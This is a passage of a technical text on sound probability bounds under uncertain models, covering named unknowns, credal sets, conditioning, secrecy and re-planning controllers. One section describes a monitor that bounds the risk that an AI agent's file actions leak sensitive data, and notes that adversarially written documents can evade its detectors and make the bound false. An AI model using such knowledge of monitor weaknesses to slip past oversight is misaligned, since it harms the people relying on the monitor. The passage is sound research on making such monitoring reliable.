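R(g∘f) ⊆ R(g)∘R(f).

An engineer can combine the components with their names and then discard the names, or discard the names first and compose the sets step by step. The first method's set always lies inside the second's, so step-by-step composition is sound but can be looser. This is because, with names, one setting of g's unknowns applies to every output of f, while without them nature can pick a separate setting for each output or the same one every time. Rectangular sets lose precision for the same reason.

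The tighter bound is sound only if unknowns that share a name are always equal. If an engineer gives one name to two unknowns that can differ, the model gives a risk of 0.5 when the real risk may be 0.75. When in doubt, separate names are the cautious choice. Names also do not account for correlated chance events. If the two monitors have separately named miss rates of up to 0.1, the program still treats the misses as independent and calculates 0.01 for a double miss. The model has to include a common cause, such as the shared temperature sensor, explicitly.

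### A programming language with named unknowns

Staton spoke about this research at a meeting of the Safeguarded AI programme in March 2024. ARIA's *Programme Discussion Report* (2024) calls named unknowns a tractable direction, but leaves open how to implement the names and whether they help in practice. In 2026, Liell-Cock and Staton published a Haskell library that implements the names, which is also the source of the road-crossing robot.

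In the robot program, each of the two moves has a separately named success probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The library computes the robot's probability of reaching the far side for all four combinations of the extreme values, which gives 0.36, 0.54, 0.54 and 0.81. The overall range is therefore [0.36, 0.81].

The names are part of the program's type, so the compiler can check them before the program runs. If two pieces of code on the same path use the same name, the compiler reports an error, since the programmer might mean either the same draw or a new draw from the same urn. The "tag" command gives each use of a component its own names. An engineer can then write the robot's dynamics once and use them for both moves without accidentally linking the moves.

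Bounds can still be wrong when components share an unknown probability. Suppose two valves of the same make open independently with the same unknown probability θ between 0.2 and 0.8. The probability that exactly one opens is 2θ(1 − θ), which peaks at 0.5 when θ = 0.5. If a program makes one named choice between 0.2 and 0.8 and uses the result for both valves, it covers only the two end values and mixtures of the outcomes they produce. It therefore reports an upper bound of 0.32, which is false if θ is 0.5. Using a separate named choice for each valve gives an upper bound of 0.68, which is sound but higher than necessary.

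The library offers three ways to calculate bounds. The first is the exact enumeration used for the robot, which takes twice as long with each added unknown. Liell-Cock and Staton note that computing tight bounds is #P-hard in general, so there is probably no method that is always fast.

The second way is the interval method from the background section. It replaces each unknown weight with the interval [0, 1] and drops the constraint that the weights of an unknown's two outcomes add up to 1. For a single robot move that succeeds with probability 0.6 under one outcome and 0.9 under the other, it gives a range from 0 to 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5, which is useless. The method also handles each final result separately. Suppose the program with one urn scores 10 for green, −10 for blue and 0 for red. The exact expected score is 0, because green and blue are always equally likely, but the interval method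 gives a range from −5 to 5, the same as for two urns.

The third way searches for the worst case by gradient descent, which follows the slope of the risk as the unknowns change. The search can stop at a point that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst overall, so its answer is an estimate, not a sound bound. On urns with increasing numbers of colours, it stayed accurate only up to nine colours, with seven unknowns.

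### Checking the actions of AI agents

An AI agent that works on a company's computers can read, change and send files. A security monitor can check each action against a policy before it happens, but some of the facts it needs are uncertain, such as whether a document contains personal data. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) bounds the probability that an action breaks the policy, however these facts are correlated.

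A simple monitor turns each probability into a yes or a no. Suppose two messages are confidential with probabilities 0.45 and 0.25, and the agent wants to send a summary of both to an outside service. With a cut-off of 0.5, the monitor treats both as not confidential and allows the action. But the probability that at least one is confidential is 0.59 if the two are independent, and could be as high as 0.7 if they are not.

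In the paper's main example, an agent removes sensitive data from file A with a redaction tool, merges the result with file B, and sends it to an outsider. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction fails with probability 0.1. Sensitive data leaks if A is sensitive and the redaction fails, or if B is sensitive. Under independence, the first of these has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the leak has probability

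0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272.

The Fréchet bounds give at most min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.1 for the first, and at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 for the leak. A monitor that blocks actions with a risk of 30% or more would stop this action only if it used the Fréchet bound. Assuming independence can produce a much larger error than this. For example, running the same redaction tool twice on one file does not square its failure probability if the tool misses the same data both times.

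Applying the Fréchet bounds one step at a time can be too pessimistic when a fact occurs more than once. Suppose a leak requires the same redaction failure, with probability 0.1, together with either of two sensitive files. Bounding each route separately and adding gives 0.2, although no leak can happen without the failure, so the risk is at most 0.1. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore consider all the facts together. Their exact method assigns an unknown probability to every combination of true and false facts. It then maximises the total probability of the unsafe combinations under three conditions:

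- combinations that contradict the rules, such as a copy that is harmless when the original is sensitive, have probability 0;
- each initial fact has a total probability within its known range;
- all the probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1.

This is a linear program, but its size doubles with each fact, and thirty facts give about a billion combinations. A faster version keeps only the probability of each fact and each pair of facts, which is 465 numbers for thirty facts (30 + 435). It requires these numbers to form a positive semidefinite matrix, so that no weighted sum of the facts has a negative expected square. Every distribution meets this condition, but so do some sets of numbers that no distribution produces. The method therefore maximises over a larger set, so its maximum is never below the exact one. But as with value iteration, a solver that stops too early could return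 a figure that is too low.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the fast version on 197 sequences of shell commands from the Intercode benchmark and 377 agent runs from the ATBench benchmark. They counted an action as unsafe if its exact worst-case risk exceeded a threshold of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Security is the share of unsafe actions that a method blocked. Utility is the share of blocked actions that were unsafe. The table gives the range over the three thresholds. Praline is an earlier program that also allows for correlation.

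| Method | Intercode security | Intercode utility | ATBench security | ATBench utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast version | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.983–1.000 |
| Praline | 1.000 | 0.971–0.979 | 1.000 | 0.996–1.000 |
| Sampling, assuming independence | 0.600–0.702 | 1.000 | 0.787–0.919 | 1.000 |
| Yes-or-no facts | 0.702–0.939 | 0.969–1.000 | 0.835–0.965 | 0.949–1.000 |

The fast version took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average, compared with 1.0 and 7.2 seconds for Praline. On a third set of tasks, about leaks from cryptographic software, both scored perfectly, but Praline was faster, taking 0.3 seconds compared with 1.9.

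These scores measure how closely each method follows the exact worst case, not how many real leaks it would prevent. The probabilities in the two agent benchmarks were random numbers, and the tests excluded tasks with more than 12 initial facts and rules. The comparison also disadvantages the sampling method, which picked each probability at random from its range instead of using the upper end. When a second test on Intercode used the upper end, the sampling method's security rose to between 0.830 and 0.958. The independence assumption alone therefore caused the method to allow between 4% and 17% of the unsafe actions.

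Assuming independence can also make a monitor too strict. If two files are always sensitive together, each with probability 0.1, the probability that at least one is sensitive is 0.1, but assuming independence gives 0.19. When the researchers made all the input files in the Intercode tasks positively correlated and set the threshold at 0.2, the utility of the sampling method fell to 0.606. The fast version, which can account for known correlations, scored 0.982.

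On long runs the bound tends towards 1. If an agent merges 100 files, each sensitive with probability 0.01, and nothing is assumed about how they are correlated, the upper bound on the probability that the result is sensitive is 1. The probability would be 0.63 if the files were independent, and 0.01 if the same customer record accounted for every sensitive case. Only information about the correlations can narrow this range. The monitor also needs a rule for what each command does to sensitive data, which is hard to supply when agents write and run their own scripts.

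The method allows for any correlation between the facts, but it requires their probabilities to be correct. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers cannot affect how often the tools fail. A detector that misses 1% of ordinary documents may miss nearly all documents written to deceive it. Its true failure rate is then outside the range that the monitor uses, and the bound can be false.

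## Which kinds of guarantee carry over and which do not

Most of the bounds so far limit the probability of harm within a fixed time. People also want to know that a robot will finish its job, that a controller is no worse than doing nothing, or that a program does not leak a secret. The worst-case argument applies to any number F(P) that depends only on the distribution P of the closed loop. If the true distribution P* is in the credal set K, then F(P*) is at most the maximum of F over K. Mistakes arise when an engineer assembles that maximum from separate bounds, or when the property belongs to the set as a whole rather than to each distribution in it. A bound can also fail if the controller in use is not the one the engineer analysed.

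### Safety, goals and costs

A bound on harm within N steps carries over by the induction in the section on trajectories. A robot that never moves may meet such a bound, so designers often want a lower bound on the probability of reaching a goal without causing harm first. For this bound, the recursion gives goal states the value 1 and unsafe states the value 0, and at all other states it takes the minimum over the allowed transition probabilities.

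Suppose that at each step a robot reaches its goal with probability between 0.3 and 0.5, has an accident with probability between 0.05 and 0.1, and otherwise stays where it is. With one step left, the guaranteed probability of success is 0.3. With two steps left, the worst case combines the lowest success probability with the highest accident probability, which gives 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.48. In that worst case, the robot has an accident with probability 0.16 and has not moved with probability 0.36.

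Expected cost carries over because, like the probability of an event, it is linear in the distribution. Suppose a delivery costs £1 if it is on time, £5 if it is late and £50 if the vehicle crashes. If the probability of a crash is between 0.01 and 0.03, and that of a late delivery between 0.1 and 0.2, the expected cost is at most

0.03 × 50 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.77 × 1 = £3.27.

For a run of many steps, the recursion works backwards, adding the cost of each step, which must be known or bounded from above. Without a time limit, the bound on the expected total cost may be infinite. If a machine costs £1 per step until it stops, and it stops with probability at least 0.01 at each step, the expected cost is at most £100, but there is no finite bound if the stopping probability can be 0.

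### Claims that something eventually happens

A lower bound of zero can also prevent us from guaranteeing claims such as "the robot will eventually leave the room". If the probability that an attempt succeeds lies in [0, 0.2], nature can make every attempt fail, as in the section on finite models. Cleaveland and colleagues avoid this problem in their braking study by considering only safety properties, which a finite trajectory can violate, and by using only stable models, in which every possible transition has a lower bound above zero.

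Lower bounds of zero are common in practice. A Clopper–Pearson interval starts at 0 whenever the event never occurred in the data. An engineer might replace the 0 with 0.000001 so that a program accepts the model. This raises the guaranteed probability of success from 0 to about 0.00001 over ten attempts, but to 1 over unlimited attempts, which the data do not justify.

A guarantee of eventual success also needs one positive lower bound on the probability of success that holds at every attempt, however late. Suppose a door mechanism wears out, so that attempt n succeeds with probability 0.2/n². Every attempt can succeed, but the probability that any of them ever does is only about 0.30. A guarantee with a deadline is often more useful. If each attempt succeeds with probability at least 0.01, whatever happened before, then at least one of the first 100 succeeds with probability at least 0.63.

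### Comparisons with a baseline

An upper bound on harm relative to doing nothing, one of the specifications that Ammann has in mind, compares two risks. Suppose there are two candidate models:

| | Harm with the controller | Harm without it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Model 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |

If model 1 is true, the controller makes harm ten times as likely. Comparing the upper probabilities of harm with and without the controller doesn't reveal this increase. Both are 0.12, so their difference is zero, because both come from model 2.

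Subtracting the lower probability without the controller from the upper probability with it gives 0.12 − 0.01 = 0.11. This bound is sound because no model has a probability above 0.12 with the controller or below 0.01 without it. It is loose because the 0.12 comes from model 2 and the 0.01 from model 1. Subtracting within each model and then taking the maximum gives the exact answer, 0.09.

When the models form a continuous range, the engineer can divide it into pieces, as in the sensor example in the section on trajectories. Suppose the risk is θ without the controller and θ + 0.01 with it, for an unknown θ between 0.1 and 0.3. The true increase is 0.01, but subtracting the lowest risk without the controller from the highest risk with it gives a bound of 0.31 − 0.10 = 0.21. Dividing the range into ten equal pieces and doing the same subtraction in each lowers the bound to 0.03.

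A specification must also define "relative to doing nothing". In model 2, the controller might cause harm in 12% of runs that would otherwise have been safe and prevent harm in a different 12%, so that the probability of harm is the same with and without it. We cannot rule this out from the two risks alone. By the Fréchet bounds in the previous section, the probability of harm with the controller but not without it is at most 0.10 in model 1 and 0.12 in model 2. Tightening these bounds requires a model of what would have happened in the same run without the controller.

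### Conditional probabilities

An operator who sees a warning light wants to know the probability of an accident given the warning. This is the probability of both events divided by the probability of the warning. Suppose the credal set allows these ranges:

- a warning and an accident: 0.01 to 0.02;
- a warning and no accident: 0.04 to 0.08.

The probability of a warning is then between 0.05 and 0.10. Dividing the upper bound on the numerator by the lower bound on the denominator gives a sound upper bound of 0.02/0.05 = 0.4. Calculating the two together gives a tighter bound, because when the numerator is 0.02, the denominator is at least 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06. The exact maximum is therefore one third.

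Dividing the upper bound on the numerator by the upper bound on the denominator gives 0.2, which is too low. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) compares several ways of updating a set of distributions, including Dempster's rule, which does this division. The generalized Bayes rule instead conditions each distribution separately and takes the extremes of the results. It is the right rule for a safety bound because if P* is in the original set, then P* conditioned on the warning is in the updated set.

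*Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation: Sound Inference and Application to Privacy* (Calderón Trilla, Hicks and colleagues, 2020) explains that abstractions like Monniaux's, which track only upper bounds, cannot support conditioning because they can't exclude a denominator of zero. Its method therefore keeps lower and upper bounds on the number of possible states, the probability of each state and the total probability. To condition, it divides upper bounds by the lower bound on the total probability, which must be above zero.

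A privacy monitor uses the method to let companies ask questions about a person's date of birth. The monitor answers a question only if no possible answer would let the company guess the full date with a probability above a threshold t. Suppose the company considers 365 days and 37 years equally likely, so that a guess succeeds with probability 1/13,505. It asks whether the birthday falls in the week starting on day 260. A "yes" would leave seven days and raise the probability to 1/259, so the monitor answers if t is at least that high.

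Suppose the answer is "no" and the company then asks about the week starting on day 261. Six of those seven days are already excluded, so a "yes" would reveal the exact day and raise the probability to 1/37. If t is below 1/37, the monitor has to refuse, even when the true answer is "no". If it refused only when the answer was "yes", the refusal would reveal the birthday.

The theorem guarantees that the company's probability of guessing the date in one try never exceeds t. It assumes that the company's initial knowledge lies within the monitor's set and already meets the threshold, and that the company learns nothing from other sources. Loops remain a problem because the method depends on counting states, and the usual widening makes the counts infinite.

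Proving that a ratio between groups is high enough also requires a lower bound on the ratio. Under the American "80–20 rule", the rate of favourable decisions for a minority should be at least 0.8 times the rate for the majority. Suppose the minority's rate is between 0.40 and 0.45 and the majority's is between 0.50 and 0.60. The ratio is then between 0.40/0.60 ≈ 0.67 and 0.45/0.50 = 0.90. The formula in the chapter gives the upper end, 0.90, but the lower end is below 0.8, so these ranges do not prove compliance.

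### Observations that widen every interval

Conditioning can also cause dilation, where the interval widens whatever the observed result, as with the painted coin described earlier. In an example by Gong and Meng, two patients, Oreta and Tang, take part in a trial of two treatments, and a fair draw decides who gets which. Before the draw, the probability that Oreta improves more than Tang is exactly 1/2, by symmetry. After the draw, it can be anything from 0 to 1, whichever treatment she received.

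To see why, let q be the probability that Oreta does better if she receives the first treatment. By symmetry, it is 1 − q if she receives the second. Averaging over the draw gives

½q + ½(1 − q) = ½,

so the unknown q cancels out. The result of the draw leaves either q or 1 − q, and nobody knows q. Under any single value of q, the two possible answers still average to 1/2.

Both ranges are sound, but the value 1/2 applies to the trial before the draw, while the range from 0 to 1 applies to Oreta once her treatment is known. Similarly, a safety certificate that bounds the overall risk does not guarantee the same bound after a particular observation. If the overall risk is at most 0.01, the risk given an observation that occurs 2% of the time could be as high as 0.01/0.02 = 0.5. An operator who needs a guarantee after that observation has to bound the conditional risk directly.

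*Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) explores updating rules that can narrow the range of probabilities instead of widening it. The narrower range is a safety bound only if somebody proves that the true conditional distribution is still inside. The generalized Bayes rule guarantees this whenever the original set contains P*.

### Secrets and other properties of several runs

A single run shows whether a robot hits a wall, but checking whether a program keeps a secret requires comparing runs, because an observer learns something if different secrets lead to different outputs. Computer scientists call such properties of sets of runs hyperproperties.

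*Hyper Hoare Logic* (2023) gives the example of a program that adds an arbitrary whole number y to a secret number h and publishes the sum. Since y can be anything, the sum reveals nothing certain about h. Now suppose the finished program uses only values of y up to 9. The original design allowed every run of the finished program, so any proof that each run is safe on its own still holds. But a published sum of 20 now reveals that h is at least 11, because the finished program no longer has the runs in which a larger y and a smaller h gave the same sum.

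Replacing a design with a more specific version is called refinement. According to *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011), Jacob showed in 1989 that refinement does not always preserve security. One exception is observational determinism, which requires that any two runs with the same public inputs also have the same public outputs. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) notes that refinement preserves this property, because removing runs cannot create a pair that breaks the rule.

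Credal sets raise the same problem. Suppose a secret bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a system publishes a bit that is 1 with probability between 0.2 and 0.8 for either secret. The published bit can reveal information about the secret even though the two intervals are identical, because the real system may publish 1 with probability 0.8 when the secret is 1 and 0.2 when it is 0. If an observer of that system sees a 1, the secret is 1 with probability 0.8. Secrecy would carry over if the published bit were independent of the secret under every distribution in the set, for example because the probability of publishing 1 was unknown but the same for both secrets.

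*Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (Attiya and Enea, 2019) describes a subtler leak in a program with three threads, or parts that run side by side. The threads share a stack, a store where "pop" removes the most recently added item. The first thread adds 0 and then pops an item, and the second does the same with 1. After 0 and 1 are both on the stack, the third thread adds 2 and reads a secret bit. A scheduler decides which thread runs next. If every stack operation happens in a single step, no scheduler can ensure that the item the first thread pops always equals the secret.

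A real stack may carry out a pop in two steps, by finding the top position and then searching downwards for an item. Suppose 0 was added before 1. The scheduler can then leak the secret as follows:

1. It pauses both pops just after they have found the top position, which holds the 1.
2. It lets the third thread add 2 above that position and read the secret.
3. If the secret is 1, it lets the first thread continue first, and that thread gets the 1. If the secret is 0, it lets the second thread take the 1, and the first gets the 0.

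The extra pause lets the scheduler act on information it lacked in the simpler model. This can also invalidate an ordinary probability bound. If a model treats an operation as a single step, but a scheduler can interrupt the real operation after seeing a random result, the true distribution may lie outside the credal set. Attiya and Enea remedy this with a stronger form of refinement, equivalent to a forward simulation, which matches each step of the real stack with steps of the simple one, moving forward in time.

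They also list mean response time over all runs as a hyperproperty that ordinary refinement may not preserve. This doesn't contradict the result on expected cost, because a set of runs has no probabilities, whereas each member of a credal set gives every run a probability and so determines the mean.

Other researchers define refinement for particular kinds of secrecy. *Opacity of nondeterministic transition systems* (2018) proves that ordinary simulation, a standard way of showing that one model covers another, preserves neither secrecy of the initial state nor a lack of secrecy. It proposes a variant that does preserve secrecy. *On Approximate Opacity of Stochastic Control Systems* (2024) extends the idea to systems with random disturbances. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) requires the implementation to satisfy certain security conditions whenever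 the specification does.

### Controllers that learn or re-plan

A controller that learns still counts as a single fixed policy, so the earlier theorems cover it as long as the analysis includes its memory and learning rule. The guarantee fails if an engineer proves a bound for one plan and the controller later switches to whichever plan looks best at the time.

*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) gives a two-stage example that can be restated as a repair problem. A machine has a fault of type 1 with probability 2/3 and of type 0 with probability 1/3. A lamp shows red or green, but nobody knows how its colour relates to the fault. The controller sees the lamp and then chooses a repair, and the wrong repair causes an accident.

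Before seeing the lamp, the best plan is to ignore it and always repair type 1. The risk of an accident is then 1/3 under every distribution in the set. If the lamp shows red, and the controller conditions each distribution on this and plans again, the probability of type 1 ranges from 0 to 1, so tossing a coin to choose the repair minimizes the worst-case risk. The same happens if the lamp shows green. The re-planning controller therefore always tosses a coin and has an accident with probability 1/2, although the engineer proved a bound of 1/3 for the original plan.

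This is called dynamic or time inconsistency, and dilation causes it. Grünwald and Halpern explain it as a confusion between two games. The original plan is best if nature picks the distribution before the lamp lights up, but the coin toss is best if nature picks it afterwards, because nature can then make either repair the wrong one.

One way to restore consistency is to make the credal set rectangular by replacing it with its hull. Grünwald and Halpern define the hull of a set as all distributions that combine a possible distribution for the lamp with any possible distribution of faults for each colour. If a set equals its hull, every rule that is optimal after the observation is also optimal before it. In the repair problem, the hull contains every joint distribution of lamp and fault, so the coin toss is the best plan both before and after the observation, with a guaranteed risk of 1/2.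 This guarantee covers the re-planning controller, but it is weaker because the hull includes distributions in which the probability of type 1 is not 2/3.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel take a different approach in infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents in a world too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. A hypothesis can be a set of distributions that share some regularity and leave everything else open. After an observation, their update keeps two things for each distribution:

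- m, the probabilities of the outcomes that are still possible, without scaling them up to add to 1;
- b, the expected value of the plan on the branches that did not occur.

Because m is not scaled up, a distribution that gave the observation a probability of 0.5 counts for more than one that gave it 0.01. Kosoy and Appel state the theory in terms of rewards and a minimum. In terms of harm and a maximum, the controller adds b to each action's expected harm under m and picks the action with the smallest worst-case total. Kosoy and Appel later rescale the results, which does not change the choice.

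In the repair problem, let r be the probability that the lamp is red and the fault is type 0. Suppose the lamp shows red and the plan for green was to repair type 1. The green branch, though not observed, still contributes 1/3 − r to the risk. Repairing type 1 now adds r, so the total risk is 1/3 under every distribution. With the coin toss, the total risk could be as high as 2/3, since the type 1 fault might occur only with a red lamp. The controller therefore keeps to the plan, and the bound of 1/3 still holds.

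In that example, m alone would have led to the same choice, but sometimes b decides. Suppose the lamp shows red or green with probability 1/2 in each of two models, and the risks are as follows:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Green, whatever the controller does | 0.6 | 0 |
| Red, action A | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Red, action B | 0.3 | 0.3 |

After a red lamp, B is better under ordinary conditioning, with a worst case of 0.3 compared with 0.5 for A. Over the whole run, A is better, with a worst case of 0.35 compared with 0.45 for B, both in model 1. The infra-Bayesian update keeps a value for the green branch, 0.3 in model 1 and 0 in model 2, so it gives the same worst cases as the whole run, and A is again better.

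Someone who is present only when the lamp is red might reasonably prefer B. The controller should choose A if the promise concerns the whole run, but B has the better guarantee if the promise concerns each situation as it arises. The update also has practical drawbacks, since the controller has to store its plan for the other branches, and b changes if the definition of harm changes. The update preserves a bound only if the true distribution was in the original set.

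A simpler alternative is to verify the re-planning rule itself. In the repair problem, this would give the correct risk of 1/2, and the engineer could then decide whether re-planning was worth it.

### Replacing the controller

If the original analysis took the worst case over a set of permitted actions, its bound also holds, without further proof, for a new controller that uses only those actions, because the new worst case is over fewer possibilities. This reasoning does not apply to secrecy, since choosing fewer actions can reveal information.

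Otherwise, the engineer has to redo part of the work. The split that Cleaveland and colleagues make between a controller-plant model and a perception model helps to show which part:

- The proof about the controller, such as "the car stops in time if the detector never misses four frames in a row", has to be done again.
- The controller-plant model needs new transitions wherever the new controller acts differently, and the recursion has to run again.
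- The perception intervals can stay if the error rates in each state are unchanged. If the new controller drives faster or brakes harder than the cars that supplied the data, the engineer has to check this.
- Baseline comparisons, conditional bounds and secrecy proofs all depend on the controller and need new calculations.

Someone also has to check that the installed controller is the verified one. Ammann points out that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to trust that it is about the system in question.

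The table lists the properties in this section. Every row assumes that the credal set contains the true distribution.

| Guarantee | Does it carry over? | What it requires | Small case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm within N steps | Yes | Upper probability of harm | Risk of at most 0.108 for the S-W-U machine |
| Goal reached within N steps without harm | Yes | Lower probability of the combined event | At least 0.48 in two steps |
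| Expected cost | Yes | Known or bounded costs, and a time limit or a guaranteed stop | At most £3.27 per delivery |
| Goal eventually reached | With care | One positive lower bound that holds at every attempt | [0, 0.2] guarantees nothing |
| Small increase in harm over a baseline | With a joint calculation | Subtraction within each model | 0.09, not 0 |
| Probability given an observation | With bounds on both parts | A denominator with a lower bound above zero | At most one third, not 0.2 |
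| Secrecy | Not in general | Proof for every distribution in the set, or a refinement that preserves secrecy | Identical intervals, but a guess is right with probability 0.8 |
| Bound for a plan, applied to a re-planning controller | Not in general | A rectangular set, a consistent update or a proof about the re-planning rule | 1/2, not 1/3 |
| Bound for an old controller, applied to a new one | Not in general | A new proof, unless the old one covered every action that the new controller takes | A faster car may need new perception data |
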